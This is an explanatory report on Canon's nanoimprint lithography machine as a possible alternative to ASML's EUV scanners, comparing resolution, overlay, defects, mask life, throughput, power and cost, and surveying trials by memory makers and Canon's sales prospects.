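# Canon's nanoimprint lithography as an alternative to EUV

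## What did Canon build, and how does it print a chip layer?

Nanoimprint lithography (NIL) makes computer chips by pressing a patterned stamp into liquid resin on a silicon wafer, hardening the resin and lifting the stamp away. The Japanese company Canon has sold a machine that does this, the FPA-1200NZ2C, since October 2023. The finest patterns on today's chips otherwise come from extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines. Only the Dutch company ASML makes EUV machines, and export rules keep them out of China.

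### Lithography and the scarcity of EUV machines

Lithography is the step in chipmaking that puts the pattern for one layer of a circuit onto a wafer, a silicon disc, usually 300 mm across, that a factory later cuts into chips. In optical lithography, a machine projects a reduced image of a patterned plate, called a mask, onto a film on the wafer, called the resist. The resist takes on the pattern and shields parts of the surface while etching removes material from the rest. The factory then deposits new material and starts on the next layer. Lithography machines pattern the wafer one field at a time. A field measures 26 by 33 mm, and about 100 of them cover a wafer.

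A complete chip has 50 to 100 such layers, according to *Nanoimprint Lithography* (Koch and Patel, 2025), an analysis for the research firm SemiAnalysis. The transistors are at the bottom, with wiring stacked above them. A wire that misses its contact in the layer below ruins the circuit, so each new pattern has to land within a few nanometres (nm, millionths of a millimetre) of the right place. Engineers call this alignment error overlay.

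The smallest detail an optical machine can print scales as λ/NA, where λ is the wavelength of the light and NA, the numerical aperture, measures how wide a cone of light the optics gather. Deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines use light of 248 nm (called KrF, after the krypton fluoride laser that makes it) or 193 nm (ArF, argon fluoride). The best of them print lines and gaps about 38 nm wide (Sreenivasan, 2017, *Nanoimprint lithography steppers for volume fabrication of leading-edge semiconductor integrated circuits*). For anything finer, the factory has to build up one layer through extra rounds of deposition and etching. EUV light, at 13.5 nm, removes much of that work.

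EUV light is very hard to handle. Every material absorbs it, so the machine runs in a vacuum and uses mirrors instead of lenses. Sreenivasan counts at least seven reflecting surfaces, each of which absorbs about 30% of the light that reaches it, leaving roughly 8% for the wafer. A powerful laser produces the light by striking droplets of molten tin; in 2017, a laser of about 25 kW yielded 250 W of EUV. According to Koch and Patel, a whole machine consumes more than one megawatt. Only one supplier has mastered this engineering, so the machines are few and expensive.

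### From hot polymer to Canon's machine

Imprinting avoids projection. Stephen Chou, Peter Krauss and Preston Renstrom published the first work on it in 1995. They pressed a mould into hot, molten polymer, which set as it cooled (Demming, 2015, *Nanometre-scale printing technique could put its stamp on the electronics industry*). Their paper, *Imprint of sub-25 nm vias and trenches in polymers* (1995), already proposed using the process for integrated circuits. However, heat and pressure distort the mould and the wafer, which a chip with dozens of aligned layers cannot tolerate. Grant Willson's group at the University of Texas at Austin solved this with a transparent quartz stamp, which lets ultraviolet light through to harden a liquid resist at room temperature (Bailey, Damle and colleagues, 1999, *Step and flash imprint lithography*). Two years later, Colburn, Bailey and colleagues (2001)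 reported that two to three pounds of applied pressure were enough. Canon uses this Texas process, which was published in 1999, although Koch and Patel date the technique behind Canon's machine to 1996.

Willson and his colleague S. V. Sreenivasan founded Molecular Imprints to sell the process, according to UT Austin's *Molecular Imprints, a Company Founded by Cockrell School Professors* (2014). Canon (2014) dates the founding to 9 February 2001. Canon began its own imprint research in 2004 and started working with Molecular Imprints in 2009. It agreed to buy the company on 5 February 2014 and completed the purchase on 18 April, renaming it Canon Nanotechnologies. At the time, Canon sold only KrF machines and older models with still longer wavelengths, and had no product for the finest layers. In November 2026, Canon announced its first new ArF scanner in 24 years, according to Xin (2026)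 on the Chinese technology site IT168. That machine is a "dry" scanner, which prints less finely than immersion scanners that put water between lens and wafer, so NIL is still Canon's only product at the leading edge.

Canon launched the FPA-1200NZ2C commercially on 13 October 2023, and describes itself as the first company to commercialise a chipmaking system of this type (Canon, 2024). Resnick and Choi, two engineers at Canon Nanotechnologies, had reported test results from the same model six years earlier in *A review of nanoimprint lithography for high-volume semiconductor device manufacturing* (2017).

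### What Canon claimed, and what a "node" is

Canon's launch announcement, *Nanoimprint lithography semiconductor manufacturing system that covers diverse applications* (2023), gave a minimum linewidth of 14 nm and equated it with the "5 nm node". Canon expected better masks to bring this down to 10 nm, which it equated with the "2 nm node". It also said the machine uses significantly less power than the lithography equipment used for 5 nm chips because it needs no special light source. Canon's technical page *Nanoimprint Lithography* has since given a loosely worded figure, stating that consumption falls "by about one-tenth". Koch and Patel interpret this as a 90% cut, to around 100 kW.

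A node is the trade name of a chip generation, and no part of a "5 nm" chip has to measure 5 nm. Sreenivasan cites an IBM projection in which a "7 nm" transistor has a gate 12 to 18 nm long, with gates repeating every 45 to 55 nm. Companies can also assign the same dimension to different nodes. Canon assigned a 10 nm line to the 2 nm node, but Dai Nippon Printing (DNP), the Japanese printing company that makes Canon's masks, later assigned it to the "1.4 nm generation" (DNP, 2025).

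Canon's equation of 14 nm lines with 5 nm-class logic is reasonable as far as linewidth goes. Shilov (2023), in *Canon Prepares Nanoimprint Lithography Tool To Challenge EUV Scanners*, estimates that 14 nm lines allow wires to repeat about every 26 nm, which suits 5 nm-class processes and is in line with ASML's standard EUV scanners. Lines that fine are necessary for making such logic but far from sufficient, because a factory also needs the same machine to combine dense and sparse shapes in one pattern, low distortion, enough wafers per hour, a low defect density (the number of pattern faults per square centimetre) and tight overlay. Sreenivasan's rule is that overlay error should be below a quarter of the half-pitch, which is the width of one line where lines and gaps are equal. At 14 nm that means less than 3.5 nm, and Canon's *FPA-1200NZ2C* product page specifies 4 nm or better. SPIE's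 *Nanoimprint lithography hopes to make an impact* reports a talk in which Byung Jin Choi, a vice president of Canon Nanotechnologies, said the machine could meet the line and space requirements of flash memory but overlay was "more challenging". Memory chips, which store data, are also more forgiving of defects than logic chips, which compute.

### One imprint, step by step

Canon's machine begins the cycle by applying resist with inkjet nozzles, which lay 10,000 to 100,000 droplets on a single field, each of about a picolitre (a trillionth of a litre) or less. This lets it put more resist where the mask has more hollows to fill, whereas optical lithography spins the wafer to spread the resist into an even film. Software plans the droplet arrangement beforehand from the mask pattern, allowing for evaporation and for the tendency of liquid to run more readily along parallel lines than across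 them. The machine wets only the field it is about to print, because droplets left uncovered for long would dry unevenly.

In NIL, the mask is the stamp itself, also called a template. It starts as the standard six-inch fused-silica plate used for optical masks, with the glass behind the pattern hollowed out until about 1 mm remains. Gas pressure in the hollow makes this thin part bulge towards the wafer by 10 to 15 micrometres, so the centre of the pattern touches the droplets first. As the machine lets the bulge relax, contact spreads outwards and the droplets merge into a continuous film, with little chance for air to become trapped between them.

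Capillary action, the effect that draws water up a narrow tube, then pulls the resist into the hollows of the mask. This takes little pressure, less than one twentieth of an atmosphere according to Resnick (2026) in *Metrology Requirements for Nanoimprint Lithography*. Any remaining bubbles smaller than a micrometre dissolve into the liquid. A thin residual layer stays between mask and wafer, and its thickness affects the later etching. Sreenivasan gives a thickness of 13 to 25 nm under features 20 nm wide and 50 nm tall. The liquid has to stop at the borders of the field, or it would spill onto the neighbouring field. The pattern stands on a raised plateau exactly the size of the field, and surface tension holds the liquid at the plateau's sharp edge for the few seconds needed.

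Filling is the slowest part of the cycle, at about 1.1 seconds, and the machine aligns the mask with the layers beneath during this time. A flash of ultraviolet light through the mask then hardens the resist in as little as a tenth of a second. Separating the mask from the resist takes about another tenth. A release coating on the mask and an adhesive coating on the wafer keep the hardened resist on the wafer, but pulling the mask away carelessly can still shear or topple the resist's ridges, so designers keep them no taller than about two and a half times their width.

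The stage then moves the wafer to the next field, and the cycle repeats. Sreenivasan allows about 1.5 seconds for each cycle. At 100 fields per wafer, that comes to about 20 wafers an hour, including handling time. A fully configured machine has four such stations side by side. After the wafer leaves the machine, etching removes the residual layer and then cuts the pattern into the material below. The remaining steps are much the same as after optical lithography.

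### Lining up the layers

The transparent mask allows alignment to be measured during the imprint. The mask and the wafer both carry fine gratings in the corners of each field. Under a microscope, the overlapping gratings produce a moiré pattern, the broad bands that also appear where two net curtains overlap. A tiny sideways shift of one grating moves the bands much farther, so a camera can detect misalignments of less than a nanometre. Sreenivasan reports more than 500 readings a second.

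The machine takes measurements in two directions at each of four corners and uses these eight measurements to calculate eight kinds of error. The wafer stage corrects three of them by moving sideways, moving lengthways and turning. The other five are errors in the size and overall shape of the field, which may be slightly too wide, for example, or skewed into a trapezoid. To correct these, 16 actuators, four on each side, press on the edges of the mask and deform it. They press only once the mask rests on the liquid resist, because the film of resist holds the hollowed-out glass flat, while in the air the pressure would buckle it.

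Some distortions are more complicated, such as curved sides that earlier processing may have left on a field, which engineers cannot detect from four corner marks. If such an error recurs from field to field, they can map it on test wafers and program the correction in advance. To make the correction, a laser shines on an array of microscopic mirrors, which tilt separately to direct a chosen pattern of heat onto the field. The heated parts of the wafer expand and bring the old pattern into the shape of the new one. Resnick and Choi describe 500 milliseconds of heating, which fits within the time the resist needs to fill the mask. Koch and Patel write that the laser heats the mask, but Canon itself says that the laser deforms the wafer, as do Sreenivasan and the Canon engineers. An optical scanner makes the equivalent corrections with its lens and stage during the exposure, which Canon's machine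 cannot do because it has no projection lens.

### Masks and their copies

A nanoimprint stamp needs more precision than an optical mask because it reproduces its pattern at full size. To print 14 nm lines, its maker must write 14 nm lines, place them with nanometre accuracy, and find and repair faults at that scale. Projection optics shrink a mask's image to a quarter of its size in each direction, so a 14 nm line on the wafer starts as a line of about 56 nm on the mask, and an error in its position shrinks by the same factor.

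Experts disagree about how great a handicap this is. Sreenivasan, who helped found the business Canon bought, thinks optical masks have lost most of their advantage. They now carry extra shapes to compensate for the blurring of light, and he puts the smallest of these at less than 1.3 times the size of the features on an imprint mask. The patterns on an optical mask also fill 16 times the area, so writing an imprint mask often takes no longer. Koch and Patel agree about the writing time but see a wider gap in feature size, with roughly 40 nm on the most advanced optical masks and 20 nm on an equivalent imprint mask. Inspection looks like the harder problem. According to Canon's Resnick, electron-beam inspection resolves the patterns but is too slow, while optical inspection is fast enough but cannot see sufficient detail.

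The chain of masks starts with a master. An electron beam draws the pattern in resist on a silica plate, and etching transfers it through a thin chromium film into the glass as a relief. Koch and Patel put the writing time for a modern mask at eight hours or more, which makes a master too valuable to press into wafers. A hard particle thicker than the residual layer can break the mask's pattern on contact, causing a repeating defect in every field the mask prints afterward.

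So the factory prints with copies of the master. A separate Canon machine, the FPA-1100NR2, imprints the master's pattern onto blank plates, which are then ready for etching. Its target rate is four plates an hour. Sreenivasan and Resnick describe replicas made directly from the master, while Koch and Patel describe an extra step in which the master is used to make submasters, which are then used to make the working masks. Sreenivasan's economic analysis assumes at least 100 replicas from each master and 1,000 wafers from each replica, or 100,000 wafers per master. Users of the wafer-printing machine dispute the figure of 1,000 wafers per replica.

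The mask determines how fine the printed lines can be, so Canon's forecast of 10 nm lines depended on a mask with that much detail. DNP announced one in December 2025. Its engineers drew lines with an electron beam and then doubled their density through film deposition and etching, a technique that chip factories already use on wafers. DNP has begun evaluating its imprint masks and aims to start mass production in 2027.

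## Can it match EUV on detail, accuracy, defects, speed and cost?

Canon's machine prints lines about as fine as those of a standard EUV machine, and Canon says it costs far less and uses far less power. But it is slower, does not align layers accurately enough for the most demanding logic chips, and leaves too many defects for large processors. Much depends on how many wafers a mask can print before it wears out, and Canon's estimate differs from its critics' by a factor of 40.

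### Detail

ASML's standard EUV machines have a numerical aperture of 0.33 and print lines about 13 nm wide. Its newer "High-NA" machines have an aperture of 0.55 (ASML, *Annual Report 2025*), which lowers the limit to about 8 nm by the λ/NA rule. Imprinting has no optical limit, so its resolution depends on the mask. Canon's engineers cite earlier studies that resolved details finer than 10 nm (Ifuku, Yonekawa and colleagues, 2024, *Nanoimprint lithography performance advances for new application spaces*). Canon's current 14 nm is roughly level with standard EUV but coarser than High-NA.

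NIL also avoids a kind of random error that occurs in EUV. A photon of 13.5 nm light carries about 14 times as much energy as one of 193 nm light, so an equal dose contains a fourteenth as many photons. With so few photons, the number that land along the edge of a line varies randomly, and some lines come out ragged or broken. Koch and Patel write that these errors grow exponentially as EUV approaches its resolution limit. In NIL, the mask shapes the resist and the light only hardens it. Writing the master with an electron beam is still subject to random variation, but the mask maker writes each master only once and can use a slow resist that needs a high dose, which reduces the variation.

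Any roughness left on the master is copied to every replica and wafer. Resnick reports how much the widths of lines and holes vary, as three standard deviations (3σ), a range that covers nearly all of them. The variation was 0.34 nm on a master with 19 nm lines. On replicas, it was 1.07 nm for 26 nm lines and 1.70 nm for 17 nm holes, a tenth of the hole's width. Because the patterns differ, these figures don't show how much variation copying adds.

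Customers put the practical limit on feature size higher than Canon does. According to Koch and Patel, Kioxia and Micron, two memory makers trying the machine, suggest that mask roughness means patterns with features below 20 nm must be split. Splitting would bring back the extra deposition and etching that NIL should make unnecessary. Tomohiro Iwaki, a lithography engineer at Micron, gave a similar limit at a 2024 conference of 20 nm lines repeating every 40 nm, which is between the limits of DUV and EUV (SPIE's *Nanoimprint lithography coming into its own*).

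### Overlay

Resnick's slides from March 2026 give the machine's error in aligning an imprinted layer with one printed by an ArF immersion scanner. On the best wafer, the error was 2.20 nm in one direction and 2.10 nm in the other, and the averages were 2.42 and 2.24 nm. Each figure is the mean error plus 3σ, measured at 96 points per field, including the incomplete fields at the wafer's edge. The largest single error was 6.3 nm. A label on the chart suggests the data are from December 2021. Canon reported 3.4 nm for the same kind of test in 2018 (Hamaya, Seki and colleagues, *High volume semiconductor manufacturing using nanoimprint lithography*).

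Whether 2.2 nm is good enough depends on the layer. Ifuku and colleagues put the overlay allowance for critical layers of DRAM, a computer's working memory, at 15 to 20% of the half-pitch. At 14 nm that means 2.1 to 2.8 nm, so Canon's average meets the looser limit but not the stricter one. At 20 nm the allowance is 3 to 4 nm, which the machine meets. Iwaki likewise said the machine can already satisfy the general overlay requirements for the tightest pitch, although he suspected that misalignment caused some defects at a few places in the layout.

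Koch and Patel call the overlay "about 4x too large". They do not give the target, but they cite Canon's specification of under 4 nm, so they presumably mean a target of about 1 nm for the critical layers of advanced chips. Canon's measured figures are still more than twice that target. The two accounts therefore disagree less than they seem to. The machine is accurate enough for some memory, borderline for the finest DRAM, and not accurate enough for the critical layers of leading-edge logic.

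Part of the gap comes from how the machines are built. ASML's scanners have two wafer stages, so they can map one wafer while exposing another. Koch and Patel write that these scanners read ten times as many alignment marks as Canon's machine. Canon's has one stage and reads marks only at the corners of each field, and taking more measurements would slow it down. Koch and Patel think the problem can be solved, though it may require major changes to the machine. They also say Canon's alignment marks are too large and waste wafer area.

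The mask also uses up some of the allowance. Features on Resnick's replicas sit within about 1.2 nm (3σ) of their intended positions, and there is no lens to shrink that error. But three replicas of one master differed from one another by at most 0.4 nm, so most of the error repeats. A mask maker could in principle compensate for the repeated part when writing the master.

Small height differences left on the wafer by earlier layers can also cause alignment errors, two Canon engineers say in an interview. Canon's remedy is to spread a liquid over the whole wafer under a flat, unpatterned plate and harden the liquid. In Resnick's tests, height deviations were below 7 nm after one treatment and below 3 nm after two, but the treatments add steps to the process.

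### Defects

Canon measured defect density 32 times over five months on a test pattern with lines 20 to 30 nm wide. The highest reading was 0.03 defects per square centimetre. Resnick's slides describe this as stable enough for mass production of 3D NAND, flash memory with cells stacked in many layers. The readings appear to cover only random faults, mostly hollows that the resist did not fill and ridges that collapsed.

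A 300 mm wafer has an area of about 707 square centimetres, so 0.03 means some 21 faults on each printed layer. A simple model shows what this does to different chips. If faults fall at random and each one ruins the chip it lands on, the share of good chips (the yield) is

yield = exp(−D × A × L),

where D is the defect density per layer, A the area of the chip and L the number of layers printed this way. With D = 0.03 and ten layers, a chip of 1 square centimetre has a yield of exp(−0.3), or 74%. For a chip of 8 square centimetres, the size of a large AI processor and nearly a whole field, it is exp(−2.4), or 9%. To get 90% of the large chips through ten layers, the factory would need a defect density of about 0.0013, less than a twentieth of Canon's figure.

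The example is pessimistic because it applies Canon's worst measurement to every layer and assumes that every defect ruins a chip, though some fall where they do no harm. It is optimistic in other ways because the test lines were much wider than 14 nm and the calculation leaves out repeating defects.

Memory tolerates more faults because it has redundancy, as Ifuku and colleagues note. The chips contain spare rows and columns of cells, so if a test finds a bad row, the maker can switch in a spare and still sell the chip. Most of a processor has no spares.

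Even among memory makers, defects are the main complaint. Koch and Patel quote a customer's presentation from the previous two years: "Defects are the biggest weakness for nanoimprint". Toshihiro Ifuku of Canon told a conference in 2024 that most of the defects in Canon's evaluation were already on the wafers when they entered the machine (SPIE). Cleaner wafers would help, but a stray particle can break Canon's mask and so cause a repeating defect, whereas in a projection machine it would spoil only one spot.

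### How long a mask lasts

Koch and Patel put the life of an imprint mask at about 50 wafers, citing customers who have tried the machine. They write that parts of the pattern tend to break off, leaving a hole and a loose particle. An optical mask lasts well over 100,000 wafers.

Canon's figure for the life of a replica mask is 80 lots. A lot is 25 wafers, so one replica would print 2,000 wafers, according to a press article reposted on an investors' forum (*Semi-OT*). Canon is aiming for 340 lots, or 8,500 wafers. Progress is hard to see in the published numbers because Hamaya and colleagues had already reported up to 125 lots in 2018, although they used a test mask of contact holes, which may wear differently.

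The table shows what the two figures mean for a four-station machine that prints 100 wafers an hour around the clock.

| | 50 wafers per mask | 2,000 wafers per mask |
|---|---|---|
| Time until one station needs a new mask | 2 hours | 80 hours |
| Masks used per day, all four stations | 48 | 1.2 |
| Masks used per year, all four stations | about 17,500 | about 440 |
| Wafers printed from 100 replicas | 5,000 | 200,000 |

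At its target of four replicas an hour, one copying machine could supply two printing machines even at the lower figure. The supply of masters is more of a concern. If each master yields 100 replicas, as Sreenivasan assumed, the factory would use up one every 50 hours for a single layer, unless it made submasters first.

The lower figure for mask life would cause the most trouble for inspection. A factory normally checks a mask before first use and periodically afterward, because an unnoticed repeating defect can ruin millions of dollars' worth of wafers. According to Koch and Patel, inspecting an imprint mask takes about as long as the mask lasts in production. Each four-station machine would then need four inspection tools, and equipping one modern factory would take roughly a year's world output of them. If a mask lasted 2,000 wafers, the same inspection would take a fortieth of its life,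 and one tool could serve ten machines. The tool would still need to be fast and resolve fine detail, a combination that neither electron-beam nor optical inspection yet offers.

Koch and Patel expect factories to inspect the master and only a sample of the copies. Finding the right sample size would take months or years of experiments. Repair isn't an easy solution either, because the most advanced example of it in Resnick's slides is a 32 nm pattern from 2008, and repair of finer patterns is "largely untested".

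Some of the disagreement about mask life may arise because each side measures it differently. Resnick lists the 80 lots beside "ΔDD=0.1", which probably means that Canon retires a mask once it has added 0.1 defects per square centimetre. A field covers 8.58 square centimetres, so that is about one repeating defect per field. A memory maker with dozens of small chips in each field would lose at most one of them, and could perhaps repair it, but if a single processor filled the field, the defect would ruin every chip the mask printed.

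Canon's particle counts do not explain a mask life of 50 wafers. Canon wants each station to add no more than one particle per 2,500 wafers, and Resnick reports that several stations now achieve this. At that rate, only about one mask in 50 would meet such a particle within its first 50 wafers. If customers' masks fail that early, the likelier causes are particles that arrive on the factory's wafers and the fragility of the pattern. The customers' figure is second-hand, but Koch and Patel point out that these companies have every reason to want the machine to work. Canon's engineers still name longer mask life as a goal.

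### Speed and power

Koch and Patel estimate that each imprint takes 1.3 seconds, so a wafer with 100 fields takes 130 seconds. Changing wafers and taking measurements add 10%, for a total of 143 seconds. One station can therefore print about 25 wafers an hour, and four can print about 100. Canon's own numbers are slightly lower. Hamaya and colleagues reached 90 wafers an hour in 2018 by applying droplets to several fields at once. In *Semi-OT*, Canon's representative, Iwamoto, bases a cost estimate on 80 wafers an hour and treats 100 as a target.

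ASML rates its current standard EUV machine, the NXE:3800E, at 220 wafers an hour with a dose of 30 millijoules of light per square centimetre (ASML's *TWINSCAN NXE:3800E*). A chipmaker that uses more light to suppress random errors gets fewer wafers. High-NA machines are slower. ASML's annual report gives 175 wafers an hour for the EXE:5200B, but in September 2026 an ASML executive said that it had reached 135, with more than 180 planned, and that the High-NA machines in the field were available 84% of the time (IT之家, 2026, *ASML：High NA EUV累计曝光超135万片晶圆，10台客户系统投运*).

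EUV is also getting faster. ASML has demonstrated a 1,000 W light source, up from 600 W, and expects it to allow 330 wafers an hour by 2030 (heise's *EUV Lithography*). *ASML hits 1,000 W in EUV source proof of concept* (Van Gerven, 2026) reports an eventual projection of 400 to 500 wafers an hour. Canon can add stations, but each one needs its own supply of masks.

Canon's clearest advantage is its lower power use. *Semi-OT* reports a claimed saving of nine-tenths per machine, compared with an EUV machine with a 250 W source. The saving per wafer is closer to four-fifths, because the EUV machine prints more than twice as many wafers per hour. Koch and Patel estimate that Canon's machine draws 100 kW and the EUV machine over 1,000 kW, which works out to about 1 kilowatt-hour per wafer for Canon and at least 4.5 for EUV. At 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, the difference is only about 35 cents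 per wafer for each layer.

### Price and cost per wafer

Canon has not published a price. In November 2023 its chief executive, Fujio Mitarai, said that the price would have "one digit less than ASML's EUVs", but that Canon had not made a final decision (OODA Loop). Taken literally, that puts it anywhere in the tens of millions of dollars, compared with hundreds of millions for an EUV machine. Koch and Patel estimate the price at one-tenth that of an EUV machine.

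EUV machines have meanwhile become more expensive. Fortune (2024) gave a price of over $150 million. In 2025, ASML recorded sales of 48 EUV machines and total system sales of €24.5 billion (ASML's *Financial performance*), 48% of which came from EUV (Li, 2026, *ASML 2025*). That averages about €245 million per machine, including four of the more expensive High-NA machines. Faster machines have not made the printing itself much cheaper, because ASML raised the price in line with the increase in speed from 160 to 220 wafers an hour (Equibles' *Earnings Call Transcript*).

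Canon's machine costs a tenth as much as an EUV machine and runs at a little under half the speed, so its machine cost per wafer is 22% of EUV's, which Koch and Patel round to a quarter. If both machines ran without pause for five years, a €245 million EUV machine would cost about €25 for each layer it prints on a wafer, and a €24.5 million Canon machine would cost just under €6. The saving is about €20 per layer on each wafer.

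Mask costs could easily cancel this saving. It disappears if a replica that prints 50 wafers costs €1,000, or if one that prints 2,000 wafers costs €40,000. The true thresholds are somewhat higher because EUV needs masks too, but at Koch and Patel's prices of $100,000 to over $1 million, an optical mask adds only a few dollars per wafer over its full life. Resnick calls replicas cheap compared with masters but gives no price. It is hard to see how anyone could make, clean and check a plate with nanometre-scale patterns for €1,000, so at the customers' figure of 50 wafers per replica, Canon's cost advantage is probably gone.

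Canon's own cost comparison is with ArF immersion lithography, which is easier to beat than EUV. For dense contact holes 20 nm wide, Iwamoto puts the total cost of NIL 43% below that of ArF immersion. At 100 wafers an hour and 340 lots per mask, the saving would rise to 59%. Throughput and mask life were also key cost factors in an earlier Canon study of similar patterns (Resnick and Iwasa, 2018, *Nanoimprint lithography and a perspective on cost of ownership*), so these savings also depend on the disputed number.

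Lost chips can cost more than the masks. Suppose a finished wafer is worth €10,000 and Canon's machine prints ten of its layers. The factory then saves €200 on machines, or 2% of the wafer's value. With chips of 1 square centimetre, lost chips would cancel that saving if each of the ten layers had 0.002 more defects per square centimetre than EUV would leave. With chips of 8 square centimetres, 0.00025 more would be enough. A memory maker that can repair most faulty chips could tolerate far more defects.

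## Who has tried the machine, and what for?

Memory makers have tested Canon's machine the longest. Kioxia, a Japanese maker of flash memory, has had one since 2017 and is now checking whether it suits volume production. Micron has studied the method for DRAM, and a research institute in Texas has a machine for prototypes. But neither Canon nor any chipmaker has announced an order for volume production. Canon now wants customers to start volume production in 2027, eight years later than it first hoped.

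### From first delivery to production trials

In 2016 Toshiba announced plans to make NAND flash with NIL, according to Asia Times. The next year Canon supplied an FPA-1200NZ2C to Toshiba's memory factory at Yokkaichi in central Japan. Toshiba's memory business took the name Kioxia in 2019. *Updates of nanoimprint lithography for production and applications for next generation memory* (2018), a paper on Toshiba's work with Canon and DNP, reported working devices with features smaller than 20 nm. It described the machine as installed and "ready for production".

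Production did not follow, though Canon had hoped for it by 2019 and Kioxia then reportedly planned to start in 2025. Asia Times mentions continuing problems with overlay, speed and defects. Flash makers also had less need for fine lines, because in the 2010s they began fitting more cells on a chip by stacking them in many layers instead of making them smaller. According to the 2018 paper, the shrinking of memory patterns had "just restarted", but for newer products such as storage-class memory, which falls between DRAM and flash in speed and price. Toshiba's original reason for wanting the machine had probably weakened by the time it arrived.

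In its integrated report, Canon (2026) shows a machine at Kioxia "being used for mass production verification". Canon's *Second Quarter 2026 Results* (2026) explain that this kind of trial uses customers' own wafers under conditions that simulate a production line, and that several customers are taking part. In June, Canon shipped more machines to customers still evaluating the technology, but did not say how many or to whom. It has since finished setting them up, according to a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *キヤノン、ArFドライ露光装置を24年ぶり投入 12月上旬に受注開始* (2026). These trials are closer to production than anything Canon had described since the launch. But Toshiba's machine was supposedly ready in 2018, so only an order would show that the outcome is different this time.

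Micron's interest is known mainly from conference talks by its engineer Tomohiro Iwaki. His 2024 talk covered resolution and overlay. *Other lithography approaches offer alternatives* (Hogan, 2025) reports that he spoke again in 2025, about the technology's "issues and outlook". Micron has not announced a date for using NIL in production.

Canon publicised one delivery after the 2023 launch. On 26 September 2024 it shipped a machine to the Texas Institute for Electronics, a research consortium supported by the University of Texas at Austin, where Willson's group had developed the process. The institute is using it for research and prototypes, according to Canon U.S.A.'s *Canon Inc. Delivers FPA-1200NZ2C Nanoimprint Lithography System for Semiconductor Manufacturing* (2024). The institute's backers include Intel, Samsung and the US defence research agency DARPA (Tom's Hardware's *Canon delivers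 first nanoimprint lithography tool to US institute*). Intel and Samsung can therefore study NIL without buying a machine, but their support does not commit them to adopt the technology. Much of the institute's work is on advanced packaging, which joins several chips into one device and doesn't require the finest transistor patterns.

### Why memory came first

Memory makers had a strong reason to look for something cheaper, because their chips are close to interchangeable with those of their rivals and so they compete on price. In a 2017 talk, *Applying NIL for device fabrication and challenges in nano-defect management*, Tatsuhiko Higashiki of Toshiba said that smaller patterns had once made memory cheaper but no longer did. Printing them required enormous investment, both for EUV and for the extra deposition and etching that older optical machines need. He presented NIL as a way to cut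 that investment. Iwaki made a similar case for DRAM seven years later.

Memory is also easier to print with NIL. Its spare cells make it more tolerant of defects. Developers of NIL have set a limit of 0.01 defects per square centimetre for logic but between 1 and 10 for memory. A memory maker also prints the same few designs on a vast number of wafers, which spreads the cost of each master. A foundry, which makes chips to other companies' designs, would need new masters for every customer's product.

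Even memory makers have proposed imprinting only some of a chip's layers. According to SPIE, Iwaki suggested that NIL could complement EUV by taking over the less demanding layers. Kioxia has tested NIL on wiring. In the dual damascene process, a factory etches trenches for the wires and, beneath them, holes for the connections to the layer below, then fills both with metal. Optical lithography normally prints the holes and trenches separately, but a stamp with both shapes at different heights can form them in the resist with a single imprint.

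The hard part is transferring this stepped shape from the resist into the material below. Engineers at Kioxia adjusted the stamp, the imprint conditions and the etching, and used a resist that withstands etching better. They reported in 2023 that these changes reduced defects and let them etch the holes and trenches together across a whole wafer. Kioxia called NIL "a strong candidate" for low-cost lithography of three-dimensional shapes. The lines and gaps in this test were between 40 and 50 nm wide, which the best DUV machines can already print, so NIL's finer resolution matters little for this layer and its main attraction is that it takes fewer steps.

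Canon engineers Yamakawa, Ifuku and colleagues (2024) discuss similar layers in *Nanoimprint lithography performance*, namely damascene wiring and "cut" layers, which divide long parallel lines into separate pieces. They also show the first images from an imprinted metalens, a flat lens that bends light with tiny surface structures.

Using NIL for a few layers means fitting it into a factory built around optical machines. In Canon's overlay tests, the machine printed on top of layers made by an ArF immersion scanner, and Iwaki's proposal depends on combining the methods, so Tom's Hardware goes too far in describing NIL as incompatible with processes that use DUV or EUV. The practical obstacle is the work of changing a process that already functions. Hiroaki Takeishi, the head of Canon's industrial group, acknowledged in January 2024 that existing processes "are optimized for EUVs" and that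 introducing a new technology would be difficult (Lim (2024), in *Canon, best known for its cameras and printers, wants to undercut ASML*). A chipmaker would have to test the new resist, etching and mask inspection for each layer it switched, and the savings on that layer would have to cover the cost of switching.

### Canon's sales targets

Takeishi said in the same interview that Canon wanted to start shipping in 2024 or 2025, "while the market is hot", and the Texas delivery met that target. In 2024, the Japanese newspaper Nikkei reported that Canon also aimed to sell 10 to 20 machines a year within three to five years, which means reaching that rate between 2027 and 2029.

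Judging by its published figures, Canon is not yet close. In nine years it has named two recipients, Toshiba Memory and the Texas institute, besides the unnamed customers of June 2026. Its quarterly tables have no separate line for NIL and cover only KrF machines and i-line machines, an older type that uses light from a mercury lamp. Canon sold 48 KrF and i-line machines in the second quarter of 2026 and forecasts 221 for the year.

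Meeting the target of 10 to 20 machines a year would bring in roughly 44 to 88 billion yen annually at the exchange rate Canon assumes, if each machine sold for a tenth of the average price of an EUV machine, or about €24.5 million. Canon wants annual sales in its industrial division to grow from 361 billion yen in 2025 to at least 600 billion in 2030, and NIL could supply between a fifth and a little over a third of that growth. ASML's EUV sales in 2025 were more than twenty times the upper estimate for NIL.

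Canon has also built a factory in Utsunomiya, north of Tokyo, to double its output of lithography machines, including KrF, i-line and NIL models. The planned cost was more than 50 billion yen. Canon completed the building in July 2025 and has been installing equipment since. The factory is weak evidence of demand for NIL, because Canon can use it to make optical machines instead. Canon is already expanding KrF production there and expects to sell twice as many KrF machines in the second half of 2026 as a year earlier.

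### What the mask supplier expects

DNP has more direct knowledge of demand than most outsiders, since any factory that adopts NIL will need masks. It set up commercial production of imprint masks in 2015, well before there was a market for them. Its new mask with 10 nm lines, due for mass production in 2027, is meant for logic chips. DNP makes these lines by doubling, which takes the same extra steps that NIL is supposed to spare chipmakers, but it performs them once, on the master, instead of on every wafer.

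DNP aims for 4 billion yen in sales from this business in fiscal 2030. That is about €22 million, less than the estimated price of one Canon machine and under a tenth of the price of an EUV machine.

How many machines this would keep busy depends on the price of a master, which DNP has not published. If a master costs $1 million, as the most expensive optical masks do, DNP would sell about 26 a year. With 100 replicas from each master and Canon's figure of 2,000 wafers per replica, the replicas could print about 5.2 million layers, enough to keep six four-station machines running nonstop for a year. At the customers' figure of 50 wafers per replica, they would not keep even one machine busy for a year. If a master cost $100,000, both results would be ten times higher.

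A factory would replace many masters because of design changes long before they wore out, so the same sales would support fewer machines. Other suppliers could add to the total, and chipmakers can make replicas themselves. Even so, DNP seems to expect only a handful of production lines by 2030, or a few dozen machines if masters are cheap. Canon would need the higher estimate to hold to meet its target of 10 to 20 sales a year. Both estimates are far below the scale at which NIL would displace EUV.

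### Canon's other new machines

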